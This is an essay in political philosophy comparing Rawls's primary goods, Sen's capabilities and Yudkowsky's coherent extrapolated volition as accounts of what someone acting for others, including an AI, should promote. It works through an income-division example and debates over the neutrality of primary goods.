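# Primary Goods, Capabilities and Extrapolated Ends: What Should Be Promoted on People's Behalf

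## The choice between all-purpose means and people's own ends

Anyone who acts for other people needs some account of what is good for them. This includes parents, trustees, governments and any AI system meant to serve a large population. Political philosophers have mostly argued about one part of the problem, which is how a society should measure its members' advantages when judging whether their shares are fair. One answer is to count the means that help in almost any life, such as legal rights and money, and let people use them as they see fit. Another is to work out what each person would want from life if they had learned and reflected much more, and to promote that. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a measure between the two, which is what people are really able to do and be with the means they have.

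The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for counting means. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971), he asked which principles of justice free and equal people would choose for the basic institutions of their society if nobody could tilt the choice in their own favour. In this imagined situation, which he called the original position, the parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance": they do not know their class, their talents, their psychological quirks or what they value in life. They know the general findings of economics, psychology and the other sciences but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, nothing about the history or wealth of their own society. To give them a basis for choosing despite this ignorance, Rawls has them want primary goods, the things he supposes a rational person wants whatever else that person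 wants. These are rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect (the features of institutions that let people feel that their plans are worth pursuing). Each party tries to secure as much of these as possible, without caring whether the others get more or less.

The parties do not know their own conceptions of the good. A person's conception of the good is their view of what makes life worth living, including their aims, their commitments to other people, and the moral or religious convictions that give the rest its point. It need not be selfish, and a nurse's may be largely about other people's welfare. Each party knows that they have such a conception and that it forms some sort of plan for a whole life, but not whether that plan is a monk's or a banker's. In later work Rawls compared the parties to trustees who must do their best for the people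 they represent.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an AI far more capable than people. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humanity and to every subject. The AI is to act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up farther together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

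CEV has no short list of what people want. Yudkowsky mentions love, laughter, fairness, fun, self-reliance and naughtiness, along with anything else that anyone might treasure. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that an AI built around ten good principles would override the drives those principles left out, for example by restricting people's liberty to keep them safe. This objection to short lists of moral principles and ends has less force against a list of means, because people can use an income and a set of rights for hundreds of purposes that nobody wrote down.

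Yudkowsky treated the proposal as provisional from the start. He declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He also described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking humanity what it wants, and humanity might answer that it wants something other than CEV. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later summary, keeps the central idea that the AI should do roughly what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and knew themselves perfectly.

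Rawls and Yudkowsky disagree less about what is good for a person than about what someone acting for others should promote. For Rawls, a person's good is the plan of life that the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", that is, with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. The example of Fred and his boxes fits this definition, though CEV changes the person more, since it also has people become better by their own standards and grow up together. Rawls does not think that income and rights are the purpose of life, but his parties secure them as means, and once just institutions are running, he would have nobody ask how much satisfaction people get from them. An AI acting on CEV would try to learn people's plans of life, in their improved form, and act on them.

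### Means, capabilities and full ends

Suppose a town gives every resident the money for a weekly train journey. The money is a means, but whether a resident can travel also depends on factors such as whether she can climb the station steps, whether the trains run in winter and whether local custom lets women travel alone. Ingrid Robeyns and Morten Fiebiger Byskov, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2025), call these conversion factors and sort them into personal, environmental and sociopolitical ones. They define a capability as something a person can do or be if she chooses. A functioning is a capability she has realised. A resident who could travel but prefers to stay at home has the capability without the functioning. A resident's reason for travelling, perhaps to see a grandchild or to pray at a shrine, belongs to her full ends, meaning everything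 she values.

Sen (1979) proposed the idea of capability in the lecture *Equality of What?*, placing it between goods and satisfaction. He argued that a list of goods leaves out what the goods do for people, and that utility, in the sense of pleasure or fulfilled desire, captures this only through people's mental reactions. The resident who cannot climb the station steps, for example, may be cheerful about them even though they keep her from catching the train.

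These measures also differ in how much the town has to know. It can hand out equal fares without knowing anything about its residents. To equalise the ability to travel, it must learn about bodies, stations and customs, but not about why people travel. To promote residents' full ends, it must learn their reasons too, and to promote their extrapolated ends, it must estimate what those reasons would become after reflection that has not taken place. These categories overlap somewhat. Liberties and opportunities are on Rawls's list of means but somewhat resemble capabilities, while good health is a functioning that most people also value for its own sake.

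### "Thin", "full" and "thick"

Rawls distinguishes a "thin" from a "full" theory of the good. He wants to derive principles of justice from what the parties would choose, so he needs an account of what they want. If that account already relied on principles of justice, his argument would be circular. The thin theory is the part of his account of goodness that does not rely on them. "Thin" refers to this restriction, though many readers take it to mean that people have thin, colourless aims. The thin theory supports the claim that rational people prefer more primary goods to fewer. Once the principles are in place, the full theory may use them to explain further things, such as what makes someone a good person or an act beneficent.

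The thin and full theories are therefore both theories of goodness, and the full theory has more premises. Paul Weithman's *Thin and full theories of good* (2015), an entry in a lexicon of Rawls's terms, warns against confusing this distinction with the one that some of Rawls's communitarian critics draw between "thin" and "thick" conceptions of the good that people hold. (Communitarians stress how far membership of a community shapes what people value.) A Carmelite nun has a thick conception of the good in the critics' sense, and Rawls can grant that while using only his thin theory to argue for her rights. The encyclopedia's entry on the original position also uses "thick" and "thin", but to describe the veil of ignorance. A thick veil hides all particular facts from the chooser, while a thin one hides only who the chooser is. "Full ends" means everything a person values, whether or not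 principles of justice have shaped it, so it is also distinct from Rawls's full theory.

### Dividing 120 units of income

Sen's lecture begins with the "pure distribution problem" of dividing a cake among people who care only about their own slices. A similar case shows how much the choice of measure matters. Someone has 120 units of income to divide among three people.

- Ada uses a wheelchair, and half of any income she receives goes on equipment, transport and help before she can do what the others do. Sen's own example was a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income.
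- Bruno lives simply in a religious order. Rawls allows for people like him when he grants that some, "for religious or other reasons", may turn out not to want more primary goods.
- Carla loves costly wine, and needs three units of income for the satisfaction that Bruno gets from one. If she knew more and thought about it longer, she would prefer music, which would cost her two.

The divider always equalises, but what it equalises changes from row to row. Suppose that each person turns income into whatever the divider is measuring at a constant rate, *r*. To bring everyone to the same level *L*, the divider must give each person *L*/*r* units of income. The three shares must add up to 120, so *L* is 120 divided by the sum of the three values of 1/*r*. For capability, the rates are 1/2 for Ada and 1 for each of the others, so the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and *L* is 30. Ada therefore needs 60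 units of income to reach the level that Bruno and Carla each reach with 30. The other rows work the same way.

| Equalise | Rates (Ada, Bruno, Carla) | Level each reaches | Ada | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 1, 1, 1 | 120 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1) = 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Capability | 1/2, 1, 1 | 120 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) = 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Satisfaction of present ends | 1/2, 1, 1/3 | 120 ÷ (2 + 1 + 3) = 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
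| Satisfaction of extrapolated ends | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 120 ÷ (2 + 1 + 2) = 24 | 48 | 24 | 48 |

The rates are invented, and the last two rows make the large assumption that someone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Bruno does best when the divider looks only at means, and he loses half his income when the divider looks at present satisfaction, because he is already content. Ada gets 40 in both the first and third rows, but only by coincidence. Her wheelchair makes no difference in the first row, while in the third it does, but what she would have gained goes to Carla's wine. The capability row is the only one that adjusts for Ada's extra costs without also adjusting for Carla's taste.

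Dividing by the preferences Carla would have on reflection cuts her share from 60 units to 48, with 8 of the 12 units going to Ada and 4 to Bruno. That looks attractive if the divider is right about the music. If the divider is wrong, Carla loses a fifth of her income because of a preference she would never have had. Even if the divider is right, Carla as she is now will spend her 48 units on wine, which at her present rate yields 16 units of satisfaction, down from 20. Her extrapolated ends seem to call for piano lessons, or for some help in discovering music, more than for a particular sum of money. So a divider who takes extrapolated ends seriously soon has views on what form the help should take, as well as how much to give.

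The example keeps the distribution rule fixed because the rule matters as much as the measure. If the divider maximised total satisfaction instead of equalising it, all 120 units would go to Bruno, the most efficient of the three at turning units into satisfaction, whether the measure used present or extrapolated ends. Real people usually gain less from each further unit of income, which would make the result less extreme, but the rule would still tend to favour the most efficient. Sen noted that one could equalise capability, maximise it, or put the worst-off first. G. A. Cohen, in *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities* (2016 online edition), accordingly reads Sen's question as one about which metric egalitarians should use.

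Rawls would refuse the exercise. He wrote that "there is simply no answer" to the abstract question of whether one division of a given stock among particular people with known desires is better than another. He thought the justice of people's shares depends on the system of cooperation that produced them and on the claims people acquired by taking part in it. Nobody in the example produced the 120 units or has any prior claim to them. Rawls's principles apply to institutions, give equal liberties and fair opportunity priority over income, and allow income inequalities that benefit the worst-off. He also assumes at the outset that everyone's needs fall within a normal range, which may exclude Ada. The first row therefore shows how to measure advantage by a primary good, not how Rawls would divide the units among the three.

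CEV would not necessarily produce the last row either, because an AI acting on it would equalise satisfaction only if people, on reflection, wanted it to. The AI would have to work out what Ada, Bruno and Carla would each want done with the whole 120 units. If Carla knew more about Ada's life, she might want to give away some of her own share.

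## How Rawls derives the list of primary goods

The parties in the original position must choose principles without knowing what they want from life. Rawls raises the objection that they could not choose sensibly, since they might agree to principles that later ruin their plans. He replies that a choice is rational if the chooser reasons well from whatever information she has. The parties know in general terms what people's plans of life are like, and Rawls tries to show that this knowledge gives them something definite to want.

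Rawls presents the list of primary goods in section 15 of *A Theory of Justice* but doesn't argue for it until the seventh chapter, almost 270 pages later. Partly for this reason, Aguayo (2014), in *Rawls y el principio aristotélico*, holds that Rawls uses his idea of the good to explain his theory and not to justify it. That is hard to reconcile with Rawls's statement that the thin theory secures the premises about primary goods from which he argues to the principles of justice. Aguayo also cites the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought that the order of the book differs from the order of the argument. Barry's reading seems better.

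### Goodness as rationality

Rawls starts from a definition of goodness that he calls "goodness as rationality", which he builds up from simple cases. A good watch has, to a higher degree than the average watch, the properties that it is rational to want given what people use watches for, such as keeping accurate time and not being too heavy. A watch is good for a particular person if it has the properties that it is rational for her to want, given her circumstances, abilities and aims, so a good watch for a diver may be a poor one for a bride. Finally, Rawls adds that the aims themselves must be rational, meaning that they belong to a rational plan of life.

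This definition has no moral content. Rawls notes that we can call someone with the qualities it is rational to want in an assassin a good assassin without approving of assassination. He accepts this because he does not try to derive the idea of justice from rationality alone. He builds moral constraints into the conditions under which the parties choose.

A plan of life is rational for someone if she would choose it with deliberative rationality from among the plans consistent with certain principles of rational choice. The parties cannot work out which plan that would be, because it depends on the details of a person's desires, which the veil of ignorance hides from them. They can only use what rational plans have in common.

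Rawls describes plans of life as sharing a hierarchical structure, with general and lasting aims at the top and particular ones that people fill in as the time comes. People know they will want to eat next year without knowing which dishes they will order. Similarly, he thinks, they can know they will need certain general means before they know exactly how they will use them.

### The counting principles

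Rawls calls his basic principles of rational choice "counting principles", because a person can apply them more or less by counting the aims a plan would achieve, without judging how strong those aims are.

- **Effective means.** Achieve a given aim at the least cost, or achieve as much of it as possible with given means.
- **Inclusiveness.** Prefer a plan that achieves all the aims of another plan and at least one more. If a traveller can do everything in Paris that she wanted to do in Rome, and other things besides, she should go to Paris.
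- **Greater likelihood.** If two plans serve roughly the same aims, prefer the one that gives some of them a better chance and none of them a worse one.

These principles often fail to settle the matter. If the traveller wants to see one painting in Rome and another in Paris, neither trip includes the other. The principles usually leave a set of plans, none better than the rest, and she then has to decide which aims she cares about most. Even so, Rawls thinks that the principles of effective means and inclusiveness together make it rational, other things equal, to prefer greater means for realising one's aims.

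Let *F*(*m*) be the set of plans that a person could carry out with means *m*. If she receives more means, *m*′, and can leave the extra unused, she can still carry out every plan in *F*(*m*), and perhaps others. So *F*(*m*) is a subset of *F*(*m*′), and the best plan in *F*(*m*′) is at least as good for her as the best plan in *F*(*m*), whatever she values. A party who knows nothing about her own aims can therefore conclude that more means would not hurt her.

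This argument is not yet enough to produce a list of primary goods. It shows that extra means do no harm, but the parties cannot have more of everything, so they need to know which means are worth securing. The argument also applies to any object. A crate of altar candles adds to the plans open to its owner, but nobody would call them a primary good. We need some facts about human beings to identify the few means that almost everyone needs.

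Inclusiveness is also harder to defend over a whole life, because choosing a career, unlike planning a holiday, partly determines which desires one will have later. Someone choosing a career might say that she loses nothing by never acquiring an interest she could have satisfied. Rawls's first answer is that happiness depends partly on the proportion of one's aims that one achieves, and that a more inclusive plan tends to raise it. A person who would have achieved three aims out of four now achieves four out of five. Since (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is greater than *k*/*n* whenever *k* is less than *n*, achieving an additional aim raises the proportion for anyone who would not already have achieved all her aims. The arithmetic is right, but it gives her little reason to acquire a new interest, because she could get the same improvement from a trivial aim, such as putting her left shoe on first every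 morning. Rawls offers more support for his second answer, which is that human beings actually want lives that use more of their abilities.

### The Aristotelian Principle

Rawls uses the term "Aristotelian Principle" for the claim that, other things equal, people enjoy exercising their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become greater or more complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess. Rawls calls the principle "Aristotelian" rather than "Aristotle's" because Aristotle never states it outright.

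Rawls makes the idea more exact by picturing activities as chains, in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some more. A person who has started on a chain tends to move up it until the strain of learning more cancels the extra enjoyment, or until she needs the time for something she likes better. Most people therefore tie their shoelaces in the ordinary way, though Rawls imagines that a prisoner with empty days might make more of such routines. The principle does not favour any particular chain, so it fits a life of gardening as well as one of mathematics.

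He offers informal evidence for the principle, citing the spontaneous play of children and animals, how games and religious practices keep growing more intricate, and the likelihood that natural selection favoured creatures with this trait. He also treats the principle as a tendency that fear, risk or other desires can override. That makes it easier to believe but harder to test, since someone who gives up chess for draughts does not refute it.

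The parties can take into account the Aristotelian Principle and some more ordinary facts: human needs differ in urgency and recur, abilities take years of care and training to mature, and people depend on one another throughout their lives. Rawls says that the list of primary goods follows from these facts together with goodness as rationality, but he never derives the items one at a time. He writes that he will not argue the case for them because their claims "seem evident enough".

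We can fill in much of what Rawls leaves out. Income and wealth follow most directly from the principle of effective means, since people can exchange them for so many other things. Liberties matter because people have different plans, and because they fill in and change their own plans as they go along. Opportunities would have some value just because jobs bring income, but they matter more if the Aristotelian Principle is true. In his discussion of fair opportunity, Rawls says that people shut out of offices lose both the pay and the fulfilment that comes from skilled and devoted work, which he counts as one of the main forms of human good.

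Rawls calls all of these *social* primary goods, because the rules of major institutions define people's liberties and opportunities and regulate the distribution of income and wealth. Health, vigour and intelligence are also useful in almost any life, but he classes them as natural goods, since institutions affect them without distributing them directly. He leaves them off the list he uses to compare people's shares.

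Rawls tests the definition of goodness on a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-kept lawns. The man is clever enough to live by solving mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls first suspects that he is neurotic, but accepts that if this is his nature and nothing can change it, a plan centred on counting grass is good for him. The definition still holds in his case, although the Aristotelian Principle appears to fail. The man still needs an income and the freedom to walk in parks, so most of the list would apply to him too.

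Aguayo objects that this idea of the good is "technical" in Aristotle's sense, because it concerns how well something serves a given purpose, as a craftsman might judge a tool, and leaves out practical wisdom about how to live. This is a largely fair description of the thin theory, and Rawls agrees that an instrumental account cannot by itself explain what makes a person morally good. But he uses the thin theory to find out what the parties want, and a limited account may be enough for that. The objection is more serious for a reader who hoped the definition would help her decide how to live, since Rawls admits that the definition is purely formal and that very little about the content of a good life follows from it.

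### Keeping justice out of the premises

The thin theory must not draw on principles of justice. Suppose Rawls had said that liberty of conscience is a primary good because justice requires a society to guarantee it. The parties would then want liberty of conscience and choose a principle that protects it. Their choice would not justify that principle, because Rawls would have already assumed it in describing what they want.

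### Self-respect

Rawls calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good", although he leaves it out of the first version of the list for simplicity. By self-respect he means a person's secure conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out, and her confidence that she can carry it out. It matters because a person who believes that all her plans are worthless, or that she is sure to fail at them, may have plenty of other primary goods, such as money and liberty, and make no use of them. Rawls concludes that the parties would do almost anything to avoid the social conditions that undermine self-respect.

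Rawls relies on the Aristotelian Principle more here than anywhere else in the derivation. A plan that makes no interesting use of a person's abilities is likely to seem dull to her, and she will find it hard to believe it is worth the trouble. She also needs people she respects to appreciate what she does. Rawls thinks they often will, because people enjoy watching others exercise a skill and want to be able to do the same.

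Rawls holds that people without unusual gifts can also have self-respect, because the Aristotelian Principle always applies relative to a person's own talents, and each person needs only one community of shared interests where others value what she does. An amateur choir can be such a community even if outsiders place little value on its singing. Rawls adds that citizens should not rank one another's ways of life when they settle political questions, since an official ranking would mark some people's plans as less important. To avoid circular reasoning, he must derive the claim that self-respect is good from the thin theory. He can then argue that just institutions support self-respect, and that this gives the parties a reason to choose his principles.

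Self-respect is an attitude, so institutions cannot distribute it directly. Two people with the same rights and income may differ in self-respect because of temperament or a bad marriage. Institutions can supply some of the conditions for it, such as equal citizenship and the freedom to form associations, so Rawls's later list names the social bases of self-respect instead of self-respect itself. Principles for institutions can secure these bases, but a person can have everything on the list and still think her life worthless. It is also unclear how far the social bases extend. In the 1996 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote that a lack of opportunity for meaningful work destroys citizens' self-respect, and he asked society to act as employer of last resort.

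### The two moral powers

In a 1973 essay on Rawls's treatment of liberty, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected, among other things, that Rawls had not adequately explained why the parties would adopt the basic liberties and give them priority. If liberty and income are both means to unknown ends, as in the derivation so far, a rational person might give up some of one for enough of the other.

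Rawls began revising his account of primary goods in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), while setting out the Kantian roots of his view. He continued in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) and in the lecture containing his reply to Hart, which he later reprinted in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he called the original account a serious weakness of the book, because it left unclear whether something is a primary good purely because of the facts of human psychology or also because of a moral ideal of the person. The revised account bases primary goods on the moral ideal.

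In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), his reply to Hart, Rawls attributes two "moral powers" to citizens. The first, a sense of justice, is the capacity to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation, and normally to want to act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Anyone who has both to the required minimum degree counts as a full and equal citizen, whatever her other talents. Rawls now defines primary goods as the social conditions and all-purpose means that people generally need to pursue their conceptions of the good and to develop and exercise these two powers.

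The resulting list has five headings: the basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and free choice of occupation; the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect. Most of this was in the original list, and the reasons for including each item changed more than the list itself.

For example, Rawls counts the right to hold personal property as a basic liberty, because people need some material basis for the independence and self-respect on which the moral powers depend. He leaves out a right to own factories and natural resources, and a right to share in controlling them under social ownership, because he does not think people need either to develop and exercise those powers. He leaves the choice between private and social ownership to later stages, when people know more about their society's circumstances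 and history. If the test had been what a rational person would want more of, it would have been much harder to keep a right to own factories off the list.

The revision gives Rawls a better answer to Hart. Liberty of conscience protects people's capacity to form and revise their conceptions of the good, and the political liberties let them exercise their sense of justice. If citizens have a higher-order interest in these powers, a larger income is a poor substitute for the liberties. Rawls acknowledges that the priority of liberty rests on a liberal conception of the person, and not on rational interests alone as Hart had supposed. He also no longer has to assume that every rational person wants the primary goods. A woman who has never questioned the religion she was born into may not want liberty of conscience, but on the later account she needs it as a citizen because she has the capacity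 to change her mind. However, the argument is now less persuasive to anyone who rejects this conception of citizens.

Rawls keeps part of his earlier account, since he still wants at least a rough description of rational plans to show why people normally depend on primary goods to form, revise and carry out such plans. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls 1988) lists goodness as rationality and primary goods separately among five ideas of the good that his theory uses. Rawls still draws on psychology to help explain what people need, but he uses the ideal of the citizen to decide which of those needs count.

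Because that ideal consists of capacities, it may also apply to beings that aren't human. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that neither moral power requires sentience, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person in Rawls's political sense. On the later definition, such a system would seem to have a use for primary goods.

### Whether the theory is still thin

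Rawls's later definition of primary goods relies on an ideal of the citizen, which is a moral idea. Paul Weithman's account of the thin theory suggests that this is consistent with Rawls's own rule, because the rule excludes reliance on the principles of justice but not on every moral idea. The later definition refers to a capacity to act on principles of justice without saying what they are, much as one can describe someone as able to referee a game without stating its rules. The theory is therefore still thin in Weithman's sense, although it is no longer free of moral ideas. Rawls himself says that he never meant the original position to be morally neutral.

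In *A Theory of Justice*, the parties take no interest in one another's shares. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, giving them an overriding interest in their sense of justice destroys this indifference, because each would then have to see that everyone received a fair share instead of trying to get as much as possible for herself. This does not seem to follow, because the parties in the lecture act as representatives. A guardian need not care how other people's wards fare to try to secure the conditions in which her own ward will develop a sense of justice. But she does need some reason to think that a sense of justice is good for her ward, and she cannot simply assume that justice matters.

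Describing citizens as "free and equal" could also make the argument circular again. If the phrase means only that citizens have the two moral powers, the parties still have to work out what citizens are entitled to. But if it already means that citizens are entitled to equal basic liberties, then part of the first principle of justice is again a premise, and the parties' choice does not support that part.

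## Whether primary goods are neutral between ways of life

Rawls thinks that primary goods would help a monk as much as a banker. Soon after *A Theory of Justice* appeared, critics argued that his list suits the banker better. Wealth and a wide range of options help people who pursue separate plans, but may do much less for people whose good depends on belonging to a close community, living simply or keeping up a tradition, and sometimes get in the way.

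### The early objections

Michael Teitelman made the broadest version of this charge in *The Limits of Individualism* (1972). He argued that Rawls builds an individualistic picture of human nature into his description of the parties, who then predictably choose the institutions of a liberal democracy. If so, the argument from the original position is circular.

Adina Schwartz offered a counterexample in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973). As Adrian Piper summarises it in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz thought that parties who prefer more primary goods to fewer would help create a society that prefers more wealth to less, and that someone who then discovered she was a socialist would find this unacceptable. Suppose the socialist believes that great wealth corrupts people by making them care more about possessions than about their work and treat their neighbours as competitors.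 She has no use for a second house herself, and she also thinks her life goes worse when everyone around her is trying to get one.

In his review *Rawls on Justice* (1973), Thomas Nagel argued that the veil of ignorance, though it hides everyone's conception of the good, is not equally fair to everyone if the primary goods they must then choose by are more useful for some conceptions than for others. Primary goods serve many individual plans, but they do less for someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members all work towards a shared religious ideal. When the veil lifts, she may find she has agreed to arrangements that go against her deepest convictions.

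Piper points out that these critics treat the parties as mature people with continuing lives, who will later live under the principles they chose and may regret them. The bias objection does not depend on the parties being real, so it cannot be answered by saying that the original position is only a thought experiment. Rawls also compares the parties to trustees, and a trustee who secures great wealth for a client whom wealth will harm has served her badly, even if they never meet.

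### Declining a surplus

Rawls anticipated part of the objection in *A Theory of Justice*. He wrote that nobody has to accept more primary goods than she wants, "nor does a person suffer from a greater liberty". So the parties lose nothing by asking for a larger share, even if some of them turn out to be ascetics.

This works for one ascetic whose income rises while everyone else's stays the same. She can give the extra away and live as before. But the parties are choosing principles for a whole society, and she cannot give away her neighbours' extra income. The subset argument for wanting more means holds only while other people's means, *M*, stay the same. When those grow too, the set of plans open to her before, *F*(*m*, *M*), need not be a subset of those open to her after, *F*(*m*′, *M*′).

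Suppose ten farming households in a religious community harvest one another's fields by hand, partly because they see the shared work as worship. They need at least eight households to finish before the autumn rain. While nobody can afford to hire a contractor with a machine, all ten take part. Then everyone's income rises, three households hire contractors, and the remaining seven are too few. None of the seven can restore the common harvest by refusing its own rise in income, so each has lost a plan that was open to it when everyone was poorer.

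The households could also spend their new income on a school or a chapel, and each could then carry out plans that it could not have managed alone. The parties could therefore still bet that greater means for everyone will usually do more good than harm. But this bet depends on facts about human societies, and it is weaker than the claim that extra means can never hurt.

Rawls recognised a similar problem in politics. He thought of the political process as a public facility with limited space, in which richer people can combine to shut out poorer ones. A poor citizen's right to stand for office may become nearly worthless if others grow rich, even if she is no poorer. He therefore required that the political liberties have "fair value", meaning that all citizens, whatever their wealth, have a fair chance to hold office and influence elections. He suggested measures such as public funding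 of elections and limits on campaign contributions. He did not guarantee the fair value of the other basic liberties, partly because he thought their usefulness depended much less on a person's social and economic position. The case of the farming households suggests that the usefulness of freedom of association can sometimes depend on what other people have too.

### When more choice makes a person worse off

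Gerald Dworkin attacked the idea that people can always decline primary goods they don't want in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). Rawls's first principle originally gave each person the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others. Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice* that Dworkin pointed out that most people don't want the most extensive liberty possible, since they want to restrict things like drug use and pollution. Someone can decline to use her liberty to pollute a river, but she still has to live with the pollution from people who use theirs.

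Dworkin also described cases in which a new option harms the person who receives it. Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension of Patient Choice?*, counts seven kinds of harm in Dworkin's discussion. The simplest is the effort of deciding, which grows when a shop adds ninety shirts to the ten it already sells. Another is responsibility. Once a pregnant woman can choose to abort a foetus with Down's syndrome, other people may hold her responsible for what happens whether or not she has the abortion, because she had the choice.

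Other people's expectations can also make an option hard to refuse. Where duelling is the normal way to settle a feud, a man who would rather not fight may feel he has to. If the law prevented duels, he could refuse without looking like a coward. Having an option can also expose someone to threats. For example, robbers have a reason to threaten a bank teller if she can open the safe.

Dworkin's most interesting case comes from Richard Titmuss's work on blood donation. Titmuss claimed that when people can sell their blood, others find it harder to give theirs out of altruism. Donors can still refuse payment, but the gift may mean less to them when a hospital could have bought the blood. Stanners objects that an altruistic act requires only that the donor give selflessly, which she can still do when payment is available. That seems right as an account of altruism, but it does not show that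 donors will keep giving. If their motivation depends on being needed, they have lost something they valued, even though they are still allowed to donate for free.

These cases refute the claim that more choice is never worse, but they do not show that it is usually worse. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, defends expanding people's freedom of choice far beyond the level well-off citizens of rich liberal countries now have. He argues that choice, like money, has "non-specific" value because it helps people get things they cannot yet name. People's values change, often more than they expect, and a society with many options lets them learn from how others live. Schmidt grants that more choice is not always better all things considered. He also thinks some options matter far more than others, so a fiftieth brand of bottled water may add almost nothing, while being able to afford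 a car adds a great deal.

Schmidt's argument suits the parties because they do not know which options they will want. But it supports expanding choice as a general policy, with exceptions, and Dworkin's cases suggest where to look for those exceptions. An option is more likely to do harm when other people can see whether someone has taken it, when they can pressure her, or when its existence changes what her present choice means.

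### Rawls's reply in "Fairness to Goodness"

Rawls replied to Nagel, Schwartz and Teitelman in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that critics had read too much into the parties' preference for wealth. He defined wealth as legal command over exchangeable means of meeting human needs and interests, and people can hold it jointly as well as individually. The members of a monastery may own nothing individually and still rely on its land and buildings. The ten farming households could likewise pool their income and make the common harvest a condition of membership. They would lose the three households that prefer contractors, but the practice might survive if others joined.

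The citizens of the society the parties choose also need not share the parties' preference for wealth. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that great wealth is unnecessary for a just and good society, and that beyond some point it is likely to be a hindrance and perhaps "a temptation to indulgence and emptiness". He thought that people want meaningful work in free association with others. He later stated that the difference principle, which allows only those economic inequalities that benefit the worst-off, does not require incomes to keep growing from one generation to the next. A just society could stop accumulating capital. It could also be socialist, since Rawls leaves open the choice between private and social ownership.

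Schwartz's socialist could accept much of this. She may live in a socialist economy that has stopped growing, among people who share her dislike of luxury. But Rawls's principles do not guarantee her such a society, or allow her to stop fellow citizens who want to get rich by just means. So her objection is partly about what other people may do with their freedom, and almost any view that lets people choose their own aims will disappoint her to some extent.

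The religious case is harder. Rawls imagined a religion that can survive only if it controls the state and suppresses its rivals, and accepted that it would disappear from a just society, or at least survive only among small groups. He did not think this unfair, because in his view fairness is owed to people, who are not necessarily treated unjustly when a conception of the good that they hold, or might have held, fails to attract followers. He later borrowed Isaiah Berlin's idea that there is no social world without loss, because no society has room for every way of life, and some of those left out realise important values.

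Rawls therefore set a high standard for the charge of bias. Critics would have to show that only individualistic ways of life can last in a liberal society, or that they dominate so much that religious and communal associations cannot flourish. They would also have to show that the conditions leading to this result are unjust. But the critics disagree with Rawls about what makes such conditions unjust. Nagel objected to how the parties arrive at their principles, and Rawls cannot fully answer him by showing that the results are fair according to those same principles. Rawls came close to admitting this when he wrote that we can judge how much space a way of life should have only by using a reasonable conception of justice. He thought the question was then which conception is the most reasonable. That seems right, but it means that we cannot settle the dispute just by showing that primary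 goods are useful for many different plans.

### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, distinguishes several meanings of state neutrality. A procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as consistency and impartiality. Rawls does not claim this for his theory, whose principles and ideal of the citizen have moral content. Neutrality of aim means that institutions and policies are not designed to favour any particular religious, philosophical or moral doctrine, and that citizens generally can endorse them. Neutrality of effect, or influence, would require the state to avoid making any permissible way of life more or less likely to gain followers, or to compensate when it does.

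Rawls claims neutrality of aim but gives up neutrality of effect as impracticable. Freedom of religion, for example, makes it easier for people to leave their parents' religion, and some religions lose more members this way than others. Lawmakers could have adopted this freedom without wanting any religion to shrink. To compensate for every such effect, they would have to keep estimating how many followers each religion would have had under some other constitution, and nobody knows how to choose that constitution fairly.

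Compensation would also create disputes. Suppose the state tried to make religious liberty equally useful to everyone. Rawls observed that some people believe they must go on pilgrimages or build magnificent cathedrals, while others have religious duties that cost very little. The state would have to spend more on the cathedral builders because of their beliefs, and Rawls expected this to lead to bitter religious conflict. Giving everyone equal means would still burden the cathedral builders more, because their religion is expensive, but nobody would have designed the policy to burden them.

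A religious community that wants to live apart from modern culture tests this distinction better than one that wants to take over the state. Rawls would let such a community withdraw as long as it accepts the principles of justice, but its children must learn that liberty of conscience exists and that leaving their religion is not a crime. They must also learn enough to support themselves and cooperate with other citizens. Rawls does not require schools to teach that an independent life is better than an obedient one, though he thinks the liberalism of Kant or Mill might. He concedes that some children will come to believe this anyway because of what they are taught, and says that society may have to accept this consequence "often with regret".

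The parents might reply that regret does not help them much. If half their children leave after learning about their rights, the community may die out just as surely as if the school had set out to convert them. But the distinction between aims and effects still affects which policies the state can defend. The state can require a civics lesson because future citizens need to know the law, though not a lesson against the community's beliefs on the ground that they are backward. If there were a less disruptive way to teach the same facts, a state that really aimed to inform future citizens would have no reason to refuse it.

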